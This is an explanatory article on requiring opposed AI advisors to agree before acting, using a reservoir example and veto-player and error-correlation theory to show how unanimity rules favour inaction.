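# Requiring Opposed AI Advisors to Agree Before Acting, and the Bias Toward Inaction

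## What does it mean to require opposed AI advisors to agree?

Under a unanimity rule, an action goes ahead only if every voter approves it. Juries and treaty organisations have long used such rules, and engineers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). Several AI systems, often language models with different instructions, review a proposed action, and one objection stops it. In some designs the reviewers are opposed advisors, which means their designer gives them different goals or weights so that they can disagree even when they accept the same facts. Engelland reports in *Why consensus is not verification* that software developers already use review tools in which separate agents check the architecture, security and functionality of code, with majority voting for routine decisions and unanimous consent for irreversible ones.

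Requiring two opposed advisors to agree is attractive because an action they both approve is unlikely to seriously harm what either protects. But they may agree on very little, and the system would then leave things as they are whether or not that is wise.

### The parts of the rule

A full statement of the rule has to settle who may propose an action, who must approve it, and what happens if they do not. The approval part is the simplest. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, define it for a set of AI evaluators, each of which returns either "accept" or "veto" on a proposal *p*:

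decision(*p*) = accept, if every evaluator returns "accept"; reject, otherwise.

Anyone whose approval is required is a veto player. Strong support from one veto player cannot make up for an objection from another, as it could under averaging. If three evaluators score a proposal 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its average of 0.63 passes a threshold of 0.6, but under unanimity the third evaluator can block it.

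The formula doesn't specify who chooses the proposals. Whoever does is the agenda setter, and has power because the others can only accept or reject what is proposed. It also matters whether a rejected proposal can return in a different form. In *MASBench* (2026), a test of cooperation among language-model agents with incomplete information, a leader agent offers a list of meeting times and five agents vote on each. Four votes out of five count as a failure, and the leader must then find new times. The unanimity condition that de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran had no second round, so one veto was final.

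The default is what happens if the advisors don't agree. It is usually the status quo at the time of the vote, but a designer can choose something else. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), models vote on answers, and if they run out of rounds, the group uses the first agent's solution. An agent whose solution is the default loses nothing by refusing to compromise, so the choice of default can matter as much as the number of votes required.

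### A reservoir with two advisors

Suppose the operator of a reservoir above a town has told one AI advisor to prevent floods and another to protect the summer water supply. Both advisors see the same lake levels and weather forecasts. The operator proposes changes to the rate at which the dam releases water, and makes each change only if both advisors approve it. Otherwise, the rate stays the same.

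An empty reservoir gives the best protection against floods but can't supply water in August. If a large storm is on its way, the operator may propose a bigger release to make room. If the supply advisor vetoes it, the lake fills and the storm floods the town. In spring, the release may still be high after a wet winter, and the operator proposes to cut it. If the flood advisor vetoes the cut, the town runs short of water in summer. In both cases, the harm comes from leaving the gates as they are. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) endorses the older observation that a government that does not act has chosen a policy just as much as one that does.

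This conflict exists at Lake Mendocino in northern California. According to Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, the US Army Corps of Engineers makes the flood-control releases there, and a local agency, Sonoma Water, controls releases when the lake is within its water-supply pool. The two bodies divide authority by water level, so neither can veto the other. The default there also required action. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) quotes a Corps official who recalls that the old manual required the Corps to release water ahead of the next storm whatever the forecast. "Doing nothing" at a dam can therefore mean holding the gates, holding the lake level or following a written schedule, and a designer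 has to specify which. The AI half of the example is also plausible, since *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) tested language-model agents in simulated real-time control of urban drainage during storms.

Most AI advisors today have no veto. Engelland describes two of them, Adrian and Elara, which an architect at Thomson Reuters built on the same model with different analytical priorities. They argue, and a human executive decides. Water agencies often work in the same way. Sonoma Water uses daily forecasts to draw up release recommendations, which the Corps may decline. When advisors without a veto disagree, the decider is less certain but can still act, whereas a veto would remove the option.

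In practice, the line between seeking agreement and requiring it can blur. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, serves both water supply and flood mitigation (Jerrard, 2012, *Examination of Wivenhoe Dam*). In late 2010 the responsible minister looked into lowering the lake before the wet season. According to the news site New Matilda's report on the official inquiry, his department and the water agencies gave him conflicting advice, and he postponed the decision and never made it. No agency held a formal veto, but the minister's wish for agreement gave them something close to one. Floods struck in January 2011. The inquiry found that the dam could not have contained a flood of that size, so the delay did not cause the disaster, although a lower lake might have spared some houses. In 2022 a successor, Butcher, took advice from a similar range of experts and announced that the lake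 would be lowered (Butcher, 2022, *Disaster Preparedness, Dam Water Releases*).

### Why the advisors disagree

Advisors can disagree because one has made a mistake, they hold different beliefs, or they have different goals. A veto serves a different purpose in each case.

When two advisors have the same data but one misreads a gauge, a second approval works like a second inspection. It stops a bad release if either advisor notices the fault, but it also stops a good release if either raises a false alarm. A second veto therefore makes wrongful approvals (letting a bad action through) rarer and wrongful rejections (turning a good one down) more common. How much it helps depends on error correlation, the degree to which the advisors go wrong on the same cases. Some errors are close to noise. In the drainage simulations, replacing words in the agents' prompts with synonyms changed how well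 they controlled the water. Other errors are more systematic, and Engelland warns that two advisors built on one model share its training and its blind spots. Opposed instructions will make such a pair disagree about priorities but do little to stop both from misjudging the same storm.

When advisors differ instead in their beliefs, the sensible response is to pool the evidence, or to wait for more if waiting does little harm. One advisor may put the chance of a storm at 20 percent and the other at 60 percent, each reasoning soundly from a different forecast. A bare veto would block action if either forecast weighed against it, however thin the evidence behind that forecast. Better information can help. In a trial at Lake Mendocino that used improved storm forecasts, operators ended the dry winter of 2020 with 19 percent more water in the lake while still managing flood risk. Jasperse and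 colleagues call the project a "win-win" for interests that had formerly competed. Part of the apparent conflict between those interests had come from uncertainty about the weather.

Advisors with different goals can disagree even when they accept the same facts. Here both accept the 60 percent forecast, but the flood advisor approves a large release and the supply advisor rejects it because its objective gives heavy weight to the lost water. Neither has made an error, and more data won't change their positions. The veto protects the supply advisor's interest in keeping the water, so getting past it requires changing the proposal, perhaps to a smaller release or to a large one with a commitment to refill the lake first if the storm misses.

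An operator who sees only a "no" cannot tell whether the advisor misread a gauge, expects dry weather, or gives heavy weight to August. A good design therefore makes the advisor give reasons for its veto. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz required their evaluators to name a concrete technical deficiency in each objection and point to where it appeared in the proposal.

The same distinctions separate agreement on an answer from agreement on an action. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a group of agents wins if they all propose the same whole number before a deadline. Any number will do, so their only problem is coordination. When models must agree on the solution to a mathematics problem, they can converge on the correct answer. A vote on a water release has no correct answer of that kind, its outcome helps some people at the expense of others, and the status quo stays in force if the vote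 fails. Two advisors can agree about the forecast and still reject each other's proposed releases, or approve the same release for incompatible reasons. Evidence about models that agree on answers therefore applies only indirectly to the reservoir.

### The case for unanimity, and its price

The classic argument for requiring unanimity comes from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whose 1896 essay on taxation appeared in English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958). He held that nobody should have to pay more for a public service than it is worth to them, and that parliament could ensure this by voting on each expenditure together with the taxes to fund it and requiring unanimous approval. The central step, quoted in Thomas's *Knut Wicksell* (2023), is that if a project creates more value than it costs, there is in theory always some way to divide the costs so that every party gains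 and will vote for it. Wicksell took failure to find such a division as the only possible proof that the project was not worth its cost.

Suppose that a release from the reservoir raises the flood advisor's objective by 10 units and lowers the supply advisor's by 4. The supply advisor would reject the release on its own. If it is combined with a promise of later storage that raises the supply objective by 5 and reduces the flood objective by 3, the flood side ends up 7 ahead and the supply side 1 ahead, and both approve. If the release had instead lowered the supply objective by 12, more than the flood side gains, no package that only shifted value between the two could have won both approvals, and by Wicksell's reasoning none should. The argument requires that the parties have something to trade. Taxpayers can trade money, but AI advisors can trade only the terms of the proposal, so a designer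 who wants Wicksell's result has to let them bargain over those terms.

Wicksell was less strict than this summary suggests, since he accepted approximate unanimity as a practical substitute. Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with a veto among the injustices that concerned Wicksell. Wicksell's scheme also had an unusual default. As Rae reads it, the scheme required unanimity to sustain spending as well as to increase it, so an existing programme would lapse without agreement.

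The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned the argument into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on, and they separated two costs. External costs are those a person expects to suffer from other people's actions, including collective decisions that the person opposed. Decision-making costs are those of taking part in reaching agreement. Both depend on *k*, the number of people out of *N* who must agree:

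total cost(*k*) = external costs(*k*) + decision-making costs(*k*).

External costs fall as *k* rises and reach zero at *k* = *N*, because nobody will approve a decision that harms them on balance. Decision-making costs rise with *k*, and in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out the model, Buchanan and Tullock argue that they rise steeply as *k* approaches *N*. Under a looser rule, a proposer who meets an exorbitant demand can turn to someone else. Under unanimity, every voter's consent is essential, so each can hold out for the whole gain. The best *k* minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it varies with the subject. Near-unanimity may be worth the trouble for decisions that could strip people of their property, but it is not for most ordinary government business.

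A laboratory test supports the outline of this trade-off. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) had 17 groups of five choose how many votes a decision would need and then vote on a point on a grid. Each member lost more money the further the point lay from a personal target. The average number of votes that participants wanted rose from 2.18, when bad outcomes were cheap and votes expensive, to 3.66, when bad outcomes were expensive and votes cheap. No group ever chose to require all five votes. However, a group that failed to decide earned nothing for the round, which probably made unanimity look worse than it would with a tolerable status quo. The trade-off also does not always hold. In a game about contributions to a common good, Glassmann and Sauermann (2012), in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, found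 that majority rule could produce more welfare than unanimity.

When the voters are two AI advisors, a majority already requires both of them. The only looser voting threshold lets either advisor order a change alone, and Buchanan and Tullock expected such rules to produce far too much action, as when any resident may order street repairs at the town's expense. The guarantee about external costs also weakens, because the advisors bear no costs themselves. A household below the dam is protected only as far as the flood advisor's instructions reflect its interests, and the salmon in the river have no veto because they have no advisor.

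Language models can exchange offers in seconds, which reduces the part of decision-making costs that comes from haggling. But Buchanan and Tullock also counted the value of bargains that never happen, and speed does not remove that loss if the advisors still end in disagreement. At the reservoir, the loss may be a flood. The people in the flooded houses then suffer a harm they had refused, because their advisor's approval of the release had no effect without agreement. This is close to Rae's main objection to consensual decision, that no rule frees everyone from the power of others.

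### Synthesis or stalemate

Wicksell's argument leads to an optimistic prediction of synthesis, meaning that the advisors end up approving actions that serve both goals. A veto blocks a lopsided proposal and gives the proposer a reason to look for a better one. Wicksell even expected the state to do more under his rule, because people who could not be overcharged would stop opposing useful projects. The test of synthesis is whether the advisors reach an integrative agreement, which gives the parties more in total than splitting each issue down the middle. A release timed to the forecast, with the lake refilled when the storm misses, could pass that test, while a release set halfway between the two advisors' demands would not.

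The rival prediction is stalemate, in which the advisors reject one proposal after another and the default stands even when better options exist. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) argues that when bargaining takes time or resources, a unanimity rule can defeat a measure that every member favours in principle. In the experiment by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, six language-model evaluators with different priorities judged six designs for a protocol that keeps networked computers in agreement when some of them fail or cheat. All six designs met the technical requirements. Averaging the evaluators' scores approved all six, but requiring unanimity approved none. Efficiency-minded evaluators objected to the designs that stressed proof, and proof-minded evaluators objected to the efficient ones. The experiment was run only once, and nobody could amend a design to meet an objection, so it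 did not test whether synthesis was possible. Which prediction holds depends on whether there is an option that both advisors prefer to the status quo (the set of such options is called the winset) and whether they can find it in time to act.

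## When do two vetoes block change?

Two vetoes block change when no available option looks better than the status quo to both veto holders. The standard theory comes from political science. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) set aside the categories of presidential, parliamentary and coalition government and compared how easily governments can change policy by asking who has to agree, what each of them wants, and where policy stands now. His results are geometric, so they also apply to AI advisors, provided that each advisor ranks the options consistently and votes by that ranking.

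### One scale of release rates

Each veto player in the theory has an ideal point, the option it likes best, and it likes other options less the further they are from that point. Suppose a reservoir's possible release rates run from 0 to 10, and the supply advisor's ideal is 3 while the flood advisor's is 8. If the current rate is 1, the supply advisor will approve any rate closer to 3 than 1 is, which means anything between 1 and 5. The flood advisor will approve any increase on the scale, because every higher rate is closer to 8 than 1 is. The winset is the overlap of the two ranges, between 1 and 5.

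Now suppose the current rate is 5. The supply advisor approves only rates between 1 and 5, and the flood advisor only rates above 5. The ranges do not overlap, so the winset is empty and nothing passes. The same is true of every status quo from 3 to 8, because any move brings the rate closer to one ideal and takes it further from the other. That stretch is the unanimity core, the set of positions that the advisors cannot leave once they are in force. For ideals *a* and *b*, with *a* below *b*, and a status quo *s*:

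- if *s* is below *a*, the winset runs from *s* to 2*a* − *s*;
- if *s* lies from *a* to *b*, the winset is empty;
- if *s* is above *b*, the winset runs from 2*b* − *s* to *s*.

The room for change is therefore twice the distance from the status quo to the nearer end of the core. Reaching an agreement tends to eliminate that room. If the advisors start at 1 and settle on 4, they have moved into the core, and they will not both approve another change until something else shifts.

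The size of the core depends on the advisors' preferences as well as on the rule. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* defines the core of a constitution as the provisions that nobody can amend given the amendment rules and the preferences of those involved. If the two advisors' ideals were 5 and 6, the core would be one unit wide instead of five. With more voters, the size of the core also depends on the voting threshold. Constitutional Change's *Long constitutions are not garrulous, they are restrictive* gives the example of seven members spread along a line. If a change needs five votes, the core runs from the third member to the fifth. If it needs six, the core runs from the second to the sixth, and if it needs all seven, from the first to the seventh.

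These calculations start from the status quo, but they work the same way from any other default. Suppose the dam is releasing at 5, but an old schedule will raise the rate to 10 unless the advisors agree on something else. Both prefer any rate between 6 and 10 to the scheduled 10, so they can agree on one of those. They cannot agree to stay at 5, because the flood advisor prefers 10, which is only 2 units from its ideal.

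### A second issue

Most real proposals cover more than one thing. Suppose that each proposal also sets the day on which a release begins, and that both advisors prefer the same day. Call that day 0 and count each day's delay as 1. The supply advisor's ideal is now (3, 0) and the flood advisor's is (8, 0). If the status quo is a release at rate 5 that starts a day late, or (5, 1), their distances from it are:

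supply: √((5 − 3)² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

flood: √((8 − 5)² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.16

Each advisor approves anything inside a circle of that radius around its own ideal. The circles overlap in a thin lens. Along the line joining the ideals, where the release starts on the right day, the lens runs from a rate of about 4.84 (8 − 3.16) to about 5.24 (3 + 2.24). The advisors will therefore agree to correct the date, but no package that both accept changes the rate by more than a quarter of a unit. The lens has an area of about 0.54, compared with 15.7 for the circle of packages the supply advisor would accept if it decided alone.

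Total blockage is now rare. With two advisors and preferences of this kind, the core is only the line segment between their ideals, however many issues a proposal covers, and few starting points lie exactly on it. But when the starting point is close to the segment, both advisors will accept only small changes. If the release starts only 0.2 days late, the rates acceptable to both on the right day run from 4.99 to 5.01. If it starts four days late, they run from 3 to 7.47. Two advisors can therefore fix a large mistake that hurts both of them, and change the rate a lot in the process, but they can make only tiny changes once the dispute about the rate is nearly all that remains.

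Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how open a system is to change, partly because a small winset permits only small steps, and the players may not bother with those if change itself has a downside. In the example of the release that starts a day late, no package improves both advisors' positions by as much as 0.2 units. If resetting the gates leaves each advisor worse off by 0.2 units, the release will keep starting late.

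### More advisors, and advisors with several members

Adding a veto player can remove options from the winset but cannot add any, because every option that passes must still satisfy the existing players. Suppose the operator adds an advisor for the river's salmon, whose ideal release is 2 on the single scale. If the status quo is 1, the new advisor rejects anything above 3, so the winset shrinks from 1–5 to 1–3.

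If the salmon advisor's ideal were 6, however, its veto would make no difference, because it would approve every change that the other two approve. Tsebelis calls this absorption and proves it for any number of issues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). Suppose that all the existing players prefer some option X to the status quo. Draw a boundary halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the line that joins them. Everyone who prefers X has an ideal on X's side of the boundary. Any point between those ideals is also on X's side, so a new player whose ideal is there must also prefer X. Adding a neutral third reviewer between two opposed ones therefore does not make the system any more cautious, at least where the reviewers differ only in what they want.

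An advisor is less likely to count as "between" the others when there are more issues. Suppose the salmon advisor in the two-issue example has an ideal of (6, 1), because the fish do better with a day's delay. Its preferred rate is between the other two, but its ideal point is off the line that joins them, so the others do not absorb it. From the status quo of (5, 1), it rejects every package that starts on day 0. The core also grows from a line into a triangle, and the three advisors cannot agree on any change from a status quo inside it, such as (5, 0.5), even though the other two alone could have improved on it. The finding that total blockage is rare therefore holds for two advisors but weakens as the designer adds reviewers with different concerns.

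Tsebelis shows that moving one player further from another along the same line never enlarges the winset. If the flood advisor were at (6, 0) instead of (8, 0), the acceptable rates on the right day would run from 4.59 to 5.24. If it were at (12, 0), they would run only from 4.93 to 5.24.

The last factor is internal cohesion. When a veto player is a group, division among its members makes change easier. A designer might replace the single supply advisor with a panel of models that decides by majority vote. Different majorities can form behind different packages, so a divided panel may approve some packages that a single advisor at its centre would reject. Tsebelis bounds this effect with the yolk, a circle near the middle of the members' ideals. It is the smallest circle that meets every line with a majority of members on it or to each side of it. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre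 is a distance *d* from the status quo, everything the panel would approve lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. A supply panel centred on (3, 0) with a yolk of radius 0.2 might accept rates up to 5.64, depending on which majority forms, while the single advisor would accept rates only up to 5.24.

The effect reverses if the panel needs more than a simple majority. Suppose five models have ideals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the single scale, and four must approve a change. From a status quo of 1, the panel accepts nothing above 3, because the model at 2 has the deciding vote. Five models all with an ideal of 3 would accept anything up to 5. Missing votes can unintentionally raise the threshold. As Tsebelis points out, if a parliament needs a majority of all its members and half are absent, everyone present has to agree. Likewise, if a rule requires an explicit "accept" from each AI advisor, a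 crashed or silent advisor blocks the change.

These results predict blockage better than they predict change. Tsebelis (2002) stresses in *Veto Players* that many veto players with distant ideals guarantee that policy will not change, whereas a few players with similar ideals may or may not change it. Even a single advisor with full control will leave the rate alone for years if it is already where the advisor wants it.

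### Who makes the proposal

The winset shows what could pass, but the outcome depends on who chooses the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied an agenda setter who wants the largest possible budget and makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If voters refuse, a fallback set by law takes effect. The setter therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback, and can get a larger one when the fallback is worse for voters.

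The same logic holds when two advisors vote and one of them makes the only proposal. The table assumes that an indifferent advisor approves.

| Rate if the vote fails | Rates both accept | Result if supply proposes | Result if flood proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | only 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 | 8 |

If the default is 0 instead of 2, a failed vote leaves the supply advisor worse off, so the flood advisor can get a rate of 6 instead of 4. When the default is 5, there is nothing to propose. Tsebelis concludes that, in general, agenda power shrinks with the winset. In the two-issue example, the supply advisor would propose a rate of 4.84 and the flood advisor 5.24, so control of the agenda changes the rate by only 0.4 units.

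A proposer with goals of its own can leave every voter worse off than necessary. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The condition of the old bridge affects what size voters will approve, though not what size is best. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one so large that they would all prefer something cheaper, which none of them can propose. At the reservoir, suppose that a power company makes the proposals and wants as much water as possible to pass through its turbines. If the default is 10, it can offer 9.9 and both advisors will approve, although both would prefer 8, so their agreement shows only that they prefer the proposal to the default.

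Making the default unpleasant to break deadlocks can backfire. Romer and Rosenthal make this point about "zero-base" budgeting, under which a government programme gets nothing unless the legislature approves its budget afresh. Reformers expected this rule to cut spending, but it can raise spending if the agency writes the proposal, because the alternative is losing a valued service altogether.

### When conditions change

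Outside events can change the status quo even when the advisors cannot agree to change it. Suppose the release is at 5, inside the core, so the unanimity rule blocks every proposal to change it. Debris then clogs an outlet and cuts the release to 2. Both advisors now want more water released and will accept any rate between 2 and 4. They will not agree to return to 5, because 2 is closer than 5 to the supply advisor's ideal.

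Events can also change the advisors' ideal rates. A storm forecast might raise the supply advisor's ideal from 3 to 6, because the storm would refill the lake, and the flood advisor's from 8 to 10. The current rate of 5 is then below both ideals, and the advisors can agree on any rate between 5 and 7. If they choose 7 and the storm misses, the ideals return to 3 and 8, with the new rate between them. The flood advisor then vetoes any cut, so the emergency rate stays in place. A drought can also prevent a change. From a status quo of 1, both advisors would normally accept an increase, but if dry weather lowers the supply advisor's ideal to 1, that advisor will veto any increase.

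A supply advisor that looked ahead might refuse the storm release for this reason, or demand an expiry date. In *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019) model several veto players who make policy as circumstances change, and find that inefficient policies are politically easier to repeal than efficient ones. They suggest this is one reason governments often regulate pollution with quotas and technology standards when a tax would achieve the same result at lower cost. Two advisors who expect to be stuck with whatever they approve could likewise pass over the best response to a storm in favor of a less efficient one that is easier to repeal.

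### Where the assumptions fail

Tsebelis expects systems with many veto players to adapt poorly to outside shocks. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, objects that this argument holds preferences fixed, although the shock may have changed them. People usually form preferences about a tax rate or a release rate from their goals, such as growth, re-election or dry houses, and their beliefs about what the policy will do.

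Ganghof's example is the American tax reform of 1986, after which many other rich countries cut their rates. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts, and Tsebelis took this as a sign that governments with few veto players can adapt quickly. Ganghof replies that the number of vetoes cannot explain why left-wing parties wanted the cuts. Finance ministers must have changed their beliefs about the effects of high rates. If a shock can lead parties in different countries to agree, it can do the same for the veto players within one country, and their number then matters much less. AI advisors that read the same forecast may come to agree in the same way, as they did before the storm.

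Beliefs also complicate absorption. Ganghof argues that Germany's Constitutional Court is an important veto player on taxation, even though political parties choose its judges. The court's veto would add nothing if the judges' views fell between those of the parties. Judges and parties both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally, but parties weigh that principle against budgets and elections, while judges look for what is legally defensible, so they want different tax laws. Similarly, an advisor instructed to balance floods against water supply may look like a moderate, but if it uses a more pessimistic model of summer rainfall, it could choose a release of 2 and block changes that both of the opposed advisors support. To find out whether an advisor's veto matters, a designer has to compare the actions the advisors would choose, since their instructions may mislead.

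The circles are another simplification. They imply that an advisor dislikes a release that is too high as much as one that is too low, and that a day's delay is as bad as one unit of release. Neither is likely at a dam. If the supply advisor dislikes each unit above 3 twice as much as each unit below it, then from a status quo of 1 it accepts rates only up to 4. If both advisors count a day's delay as two units instead of one, the range of 4.84 to 5.24 widens to 4.39 to 5.83. The first change alters the size of the winset but not the core on the single scale, which depends only on the two ideals. Ganghof adds that without equal weights and a ban on side payments, very little follows from the number of veto players, because players who care about different issues could easily agree by trading concessions.

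Tsebelis also assumes that a player accepts any net gain from a change, however small. Ganghof finds this implausible for opposition parties, which may turn down a modest improvement if the government would get the credit. He measures this reluctance with a sacrifice ratio: the greatest distance from its ideal that a player will accept, divided by the distance from its ideal to the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1. If it is 0.6 for both advisors and the current rate is 1, the flood advisor insists on at least 3.8, the supply advisor accepts at most 4.2, and the winset shrinks from 1–5 to 3.8–4.2. At a ratio of 0.5, the advisors reject every rate, although both would gain from any between 1 and 5. An instruction to approve only clear improvements could have the same effect on AI advisors. Ganghof also allows for ratios above 1, for instance in small coalition parties that would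 accept a minor loss to stay in government. A language model with a strong tendency to agree might accept such losses too.

Ganghof doubts that data on governments could ever refute the theory in its precise form. Researchers usually place parties on a rough left–right scale, and if a prediction failed, they could blame the scale. The designer of an AI system is in a better position, because they can give an advisor thousands of choices between release rates and estimate its ideal rate from the answers. The estimate is useful only if the answers are stable, which is worth checking because the simulated drainage agents were sensitive to the wording of their prompts.

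The predictions also assume that veto players know one another's preferences. Ganghof and Schulze, in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, list complete information among the assumptions of the "pure" theory. Without it, a proposer can misjudge what will pass. Suppose the flood advisor can make one offer from a status quo of 1, and is unsure whether the supply advisor's ideal is 3 or 2.5. An offer of 4 passes in either case, while 5 passes only if the ideal is 3. If the flood advisor minimizes its expected distance from 8, it will offer 5 whenever it puts the chance of the higher ideal above 75 percent. If the supply advisor rejects that offer, the rate stays at 1, although both advisors would have preferred 3. A single failed vote is therefore weak evidence that there was no change both advisors preferred to the status quo.

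Finally, the theory assumes that somebody could propose any point in the winset without effort. A workable release plan takes effort to develop, and vetoes change how much effort is worthwhile. Hirsch and Shotts (2025) model rival developers who work to improve their proposals before veto players judge them. When the veto players are moderate, developers on both sides compete. When they are more extreme, one side gives up, and when they are very extreme, nobody develops anything and gridlock follows. Some vetoes improve proposals in this model, because a developer who badly wants change may have to produce something much better to win over a veto player who likes the status quo. Language models make it easy to draft a plan, but someone still has to establish that the plan is safe for the town and the dam, and there is less reason to do that work when a veto is nearly certain.

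## How many good actions does a second approval reject?

A veto can stop a good action even when both advisors want the same thing, because each sometimes misjudges a proposal. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied how such mistakes combine. In their model, a project is good if it would turn out better than doing nothing and bad if it would turn out worse. Each reviewer reports only "good" or "bad", without the evidence behind it, like an advisor who vetoes a proposal without giving reasons.

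### Two advisors, three rules

Suppose that both reservoir advisors now want whatever is best for the town overall. Each approves 80 percent of good releases and 30 percent of bad ones. Their errors are independent, so when one advisor misjudges a release, the other is no more likely than usual to misjudge it too. If *p* is the chance that a single advisor approves a release, the chance that the release goes ahead is:

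- *p*², if both must approve;
- *p*, if one advisor decides alone;
- 1 − (1 − *p*)², which equals *p*(2 − *p*), if either may approve, because the release then fails only when both reject it.

Requiring both approvals therefore passes 64 percent of good releases and 9 percent of bad ones. Requiring approval from only one of the two advisors passes 96 percent of good releases and 51 percent of bad ones. Compared with using a single advisor, requiring a second approval stops another 16 of every 100 good releases and another 21 of every 100 bad ones.

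The good releases that a second approval stops are easy to overlook. Given 1,000 proposed releases, half of them good, a single advisor would approve 400 good ones and 150 bad ones. Requiring two approvals would let through 320 good ones and 45 bad ones. An operator who reviewed only the releases that went ahead would see the share of good ones rise from 73 to 88 percent, but would not see the 80 good releases that the second approval stopped.

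### The break-even ratio

"Both must approve" and "either may approve" give different results only when the advisors split, which happens on 32 percent of good releases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 42 percent of bad ones (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Let *G* be the share of proposals that are good multiplied by the average gain from a good one, and let *L* be the share that are bad multiplied by the average loss from a bad one. "Either may approve" is the better rule if 0.32*G* is greater than 0.42*L*, which means that *G*/*L* must exceed about 1.31.

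A single advisor approves half of the split cases, so its results are always halfway between those of the other two rules. It therefore does better than requiring two approvals above the same ratio of 1.31, and worse below it. The table gives the net value of each rule in units of *L*.

| Rule | Good releases passed | Bad releases passed | Value if *G* = 0.1*L* | Value if *G* = *L* | Value if *G* = 2*L* |
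|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | −0.03 | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| One decides | 80% | 30% | −0.22 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Either may approve | 96% | 51% | −0.41 | 0.45 | 1.41 |

When *G*/*L* is below 0.09/0.64, or about 0.14, the bad releases that both advisors approve do more harm than the approved good ones do good, and the operator would do better never to change the rate. Above a ratio of 12.25, the operator should make every proposed release without consulting the advisors. Requiring two approvals is the best of these options between 0.14 and 1.31. If good and bad proposals are equally common, this is the range in which a bad release does between about 0.8 and 7 times as much harm as a good one does good.

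In the working paper that became *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz (1984) suggest that unprofitable ideas are plentiful, profitable ones are scarce, and the worst losses exceed the best gains. These conditions lower the ratio and, for advisors with fixed error rates, favour requiring a second approval. But an operator usually has a reason for proposing a release. If nine proposals in ten are good and a bad one loses five times what a good one gains, the ratio is 1.8, and either advisor's approval should be enough. The ratio also rises before a storm, because leaving the gates alone becomes more dangerous and a good release gains more. A rule that was right in calm weather can then be wrong.

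The approval rule can also change what gets proposed. Sah and Stiglitz consider inventors who choose projects based on what will pass. At the accuracies used here, a good release is about seven times as likely to pass as a bad one if both advisors must approve. It is less than three times as likely if one advisor decides, and less than twice as likely if approval from either is enough. A proposer that gains only from approvals, such as an AI planner that learns from them, therefore has the strongest reason to avoid bad proposals when both must approve. The second veto may then look unnecessary because the proposals have improved, but removing it would weaken the incentive that improved them.

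### When the advisors make the same mistakes

Two advisors that share training data or read the same faulty gauge will often go wrong together. To allow for this, add a term to the chance that both approve:

chance that both approve = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two advisors' verdicts on releases of the same quality. Veterinary researchers use the general form of this formula, a product plus a covariance, in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for a disease of sheep. With the same 80 and 30 percent approval rates as before, requiring both gives these results:

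| Error correlation | Good releases passed | Bad releases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 19.5% |
| 0 | 64% | 9% |
| −0.25 | 60% | 3.8% |

At a correlation of 1, the second advisor always repeats the first one's verdict, so it changes nothing. As the correlation falls, the second advisor blocks more bad releases but also more good ones. The lowest possible correlation on good releases is −0.25, where the advisors never reject the same good release. Each then blocks a different 20 percent, for a total of 40 percent.

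Errors in repeated medical tests can be far from independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed patients with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had two false alarms, but 63 did, a correlation of 0.48. Requiring two positive results would therefore have removed about half of the false alarms, rather than the more than nine in ten expected with independent errors. Consulting one language model twice could also remove fewer errors than an operator expects, and different models may share errors too.

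If the advisors' errors are equally correlated on good and bad releases, the correlation scales the gains and losses from a second veto by the same proportion, so the break-even ratio against a single advisor stays at 1.31. The correlation does change the comparison with never acting. Requiring both approvals is worse than never acting when *G*/*L* is below 0.14 if errors are independent, below 0.27 at a correlation of 0.5, and below 0.06 at a correlation of −0.25.

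The ideal pair of advisors would agree about good releases and make different mistakes about bad ones. If their correlation were 0.5 on good releases and −0.25 on bad ones, requiring both to approve would pass 72 percent of good releases and 3.8 percent of bad ones, and would beat a single advisor up to a ratio of about 3.3. If the two correlations were swapped, it would pass 60 percent of good releases and 19.5 percent of bad ones, and would beat a single advisor only up to a ratio of about 0.5. A designer testing a pair of advisors should therefore measure the correlation separately for good and bad actions, since a single average could hide this difference.

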